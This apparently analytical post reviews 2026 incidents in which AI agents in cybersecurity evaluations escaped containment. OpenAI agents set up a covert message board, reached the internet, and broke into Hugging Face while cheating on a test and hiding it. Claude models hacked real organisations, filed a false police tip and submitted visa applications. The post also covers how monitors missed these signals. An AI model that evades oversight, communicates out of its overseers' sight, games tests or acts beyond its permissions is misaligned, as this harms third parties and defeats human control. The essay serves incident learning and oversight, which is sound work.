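The first signs at OpenAI came from training runs, weeks before the test that led to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the dates from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On May 8, an agent with an impossible task discovered it could save files in the service that supplied software packages. A few days later, another agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a file it needed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates this note to May 12.

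Other agents noticed the messages and began writing their own. By May 26 agents had also used the service to reach the internet. On June 11 OpenAI started training another experimental model, which it described as "highly persistent". That model could read what earlier models had written, so a habit that began in one training run could help agents in the next.

OpenAI's account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe four occasions when staff learned something:

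| Date | Who learned of it | What they learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board |
| June 27 | On-call staff | An automated alert led them to agents using the board to move through the network | They let the evaluation continue |
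| July 5 | The security team | Agents had overloaded the package service, causing an outage | The team blocked one route, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its tests |
| July 19 | The security team | An alert flagged unusual use of passwords | It investigated and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The late-May and June 27 signals pass all three tests of early warning. The behaviour was new, staff saw it first about six weeks and then about two weeks before agents got into Hugging Face, and it involved a service that an engineer could fix. The first warning came from a team that saw an agent misbehaving and the second from responders who followed up an alert, not from a trend.

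Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. The investigation mentions this only in a footnote because the earlier training incidents were outside its scope. The researchers' account suggests that more than one person knew, even though the leaders who needed to know did not. The accounts are slightly hard to reconcile, since responders had traced the June 27 alert to the board eight days before the July 5 incident. Different people may have handled the alert and the incident.

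OpenAI admits that it did not understand the wider implications when it rebuilt the service. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect, and agents had made a new one by July 8. If investigators had spent those three days asking why agents were attacking the package service, they might well have discovered the board. The outage was a good candidate for deep investigation because it had done little harm and nobody could fully explain it.

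Hindsight makes this look easier than it was. On-call staff may have dealt with many other alerts in June that came to nothing, and without knowing how many, it is hard to judge their decision to continue. OpenAI conceded in its technical report, as quoted by Axios, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but its blog post the same day used "should" instead of "could". "Should" seems fair for June 27, when responders had found agents moving through the network, but it is harder to defend for the first note about a missing file.

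### The trends OpenAI measured afterwards

People did ignore warnings, but OpenAI does not appear to have counted the most relevant behaviour until after the attack. The second explanation, that counts were adequate and people ignored them, therefore does not quite fit the company. After the attack, it used AI monitors to review chains of thought from a training run that contributed to the main model. Complex cheating and serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common during the run.

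These trends would have been valuable in June. But the result does not show that OpenAI's earlier monitors would have found them, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. Somebody would first have needed to think of counting agents' messages to one another. The team that saw the message board in late May could have suggested it.

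A simpler count was available before the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test that the agents were taking. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Nobody could have predicted from the list of unsolved tasks that agents would attack Hugging Face, but together with METR's finding about hard tasks, the list would have been a good reason to check which ones were impossible and to watch the agents working on them.

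Counting incidents among OpenAI's customers would probably have been falsely reassuring. After the attack, the company built a test to measure how often a model compromises computer systems while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. The behaviour was far more common in internal tests, where OpenAI had not switched on all its usual safeguards.

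OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the alert on June 27 gave two weeks' warning and did not stop the evaluation. The better monitor may therefore matter less than OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, which requires responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

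### What Anthropic found in its old transcripts

Anthropic's experience fits the first explanation better. OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on July 21. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic started searching its own cybersecurity tests on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had held evidence of it for about three months before finding it.

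Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them, or one in 23,500, were involved in the three incidents. Reading 15,000 of the transcripts at random would have given only about an even chance of seeing at least one of the six. A targeted search was much more efficient but required knowing what to search for.

But the idea of looking for escapes predated July. METR's catalogue had included them two months earlier, and Anthropic had contributed to that report. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could have reviewed its transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The attack on Hugging Face probably gave it a stronger motive to search and a better idea of what to look for. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the search, but had not done so after a report of 44 mostly less serious incidents.

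The search also found a different fault. OpenAI's agents had exploited unknown flaws to get out, whereas Anthropic and its testing partner had left internet access open by mistake. Claude had been told it had no access, so it generally assumed the real companies were part of the exercise. This finding was specific enough to act on at once, because testers can check the connection before starting and tell the model which systems are off limits.

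Each of the three incidents involved a different model. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself that it was not. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with a trend towards better behaviour, but warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks, and one incident each is far too few to rank them.

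Anthropic's explanation changed as it studied the cases more closely. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On August 31, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was carrying out an in-depth analysis. In a later assessment, it identified two recurring problems in the models themselves. Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

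The company had already described milder forms of both problems in its system cards without recognising where they could lead. Counting the six runs would not have revealed either problem, because someone had to read the text the models wrote before they acted.

METR (2026) reported on August 31 that an initial scan of its own evaluations had produced no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is mildly reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how many runs METR scanned and how many of them could reach the internet.

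### The milder cases that took longer to find

Rep. Casar's office published a letter asking Anthropic what period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. They were not the only ones, as Anthropic reported further cybersecurity problems in September and in October disclosed milder cases from a wider search.

That search included tests in which Anthropic had given Claude internet access on purpose. Anthropic looked first for incidents as serious as those it had already reported, then for less serious ones, according to the company's statement in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Anthropic sorted what it found into four types of behaviour, including exploiting basic software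 flaws, submitting forms without permission and getting round restrictions on public data.

Searching in this order was sensible, but it delayed the discovery of the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had sent the tip five days before the search began, but Anthropic did not find it until September 28, 67 days into the search. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). The police also had a record of the message, which their system had flagged as spam, but they apparently had no reason to suspect an AI model.

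A monitor that checked only for broken rules might have missed the tip too. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude's instructions told it not to log in or share personal information but did not mention submitting forms, the action that caused the harm. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example text for its task rather than trying to deceive anyone.

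The 20 visa applications may have gone unnoticed for much longer. Hoefer gives only the months, May and August. PJ Media, a conservative commentary site, cites a State Department official who dated 19 of the applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026. If that is right, most of them had been on a government system for about 13 months before Anthropic found them in late September. If the August applications were instead from 2026, Claude submitted them after Anthropic had begun its search.

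The false tip and the visa applications did little damage. Anthropic learned of them too late to have early warning of either, but they could still be early warnings of something more serious. The count led Anthropic to extend its restrictions on internet access to all its internal evaluations.

### One run in 12 and one in 23,500

The UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, which looks much worse than Anthropic's result. KRDO, an American broadcaster, reported that the actions targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for most of these runs and an OpenAI model for the rest. The Institute said there was no evidence of real-world harm.

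The Institute's figure of about one run in 12 is nearly 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's review, one in 23,500. A regulator comparing the two would mostly learn how the tests were designed, because the figures measure different things. The Institute counted unsanctioned actions in general, while Anthropic counted break-ins. The Institute's agents also all had internet access by design, whereas in many of the runs Anthropic reviewed, the model may never have come across the open connection.

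The Institute's result suggests that agents with internet access may overstep their limits fairly often in this sort of test, even though break-ins were rare in the transcripts that Anthropic searched. Anthropic's first search could not have given this warning. The result became public on August 4, too late to warn anyone about what happened in July but two months before Anthropic disclosed its milder cases.

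### What the public could see

The public databases do not seem to have included any of these cases before the companies disclosed them. By August 18 the AI Incident Database listed the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 separately, with 16 reports each, and the British tests as a single incident with four reports. An earlier entry on Anthropic's break-ins would have been almost impossible, because neither Anthropic nor the two victims it managed to reach had noticed them. OpenAI's staff knew about the message board in May, but a database that depends on news reports could not have included it unless someone had disclosed it.

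The OECD's monitor was no earlier. Its August 10 entry, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), summarises break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents that both companies had disclosed in July. The software's explanation of its classification discusses the "potential dangers" of AI development, although the entry's summary describes hacks that had already happened. Both collections were useful for finding news coverage of the incidents but gave no early warning.

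On September 30 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) mainly reports METR president Chris Painter's account of the single attack, though he could have presented the industry-wide catalogue. Painter told senators that the break-in was "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal", which was to cheat on the test and conceal it. That detail came from reading the agents' messages and reasoning, and a tally of break-ins would not have included it.

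Painter said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which about 700, or 7%, joined the attack. His own organisation's investigation had put the number launched in the tens of thousands, which would make the share considerably smaller. The number of agents launched is uncertain even for this incident, the most closely studied AI incident of the year.

At the same hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents may never become public. Outsiders can occasionally find one without the developer's help. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, the research lab Transluce detected a crude, unsuccessful attack on a US Department of Education website. The agents responsible were presumably connected to OpenAI, but Transluce could not look up their transcripts to check.
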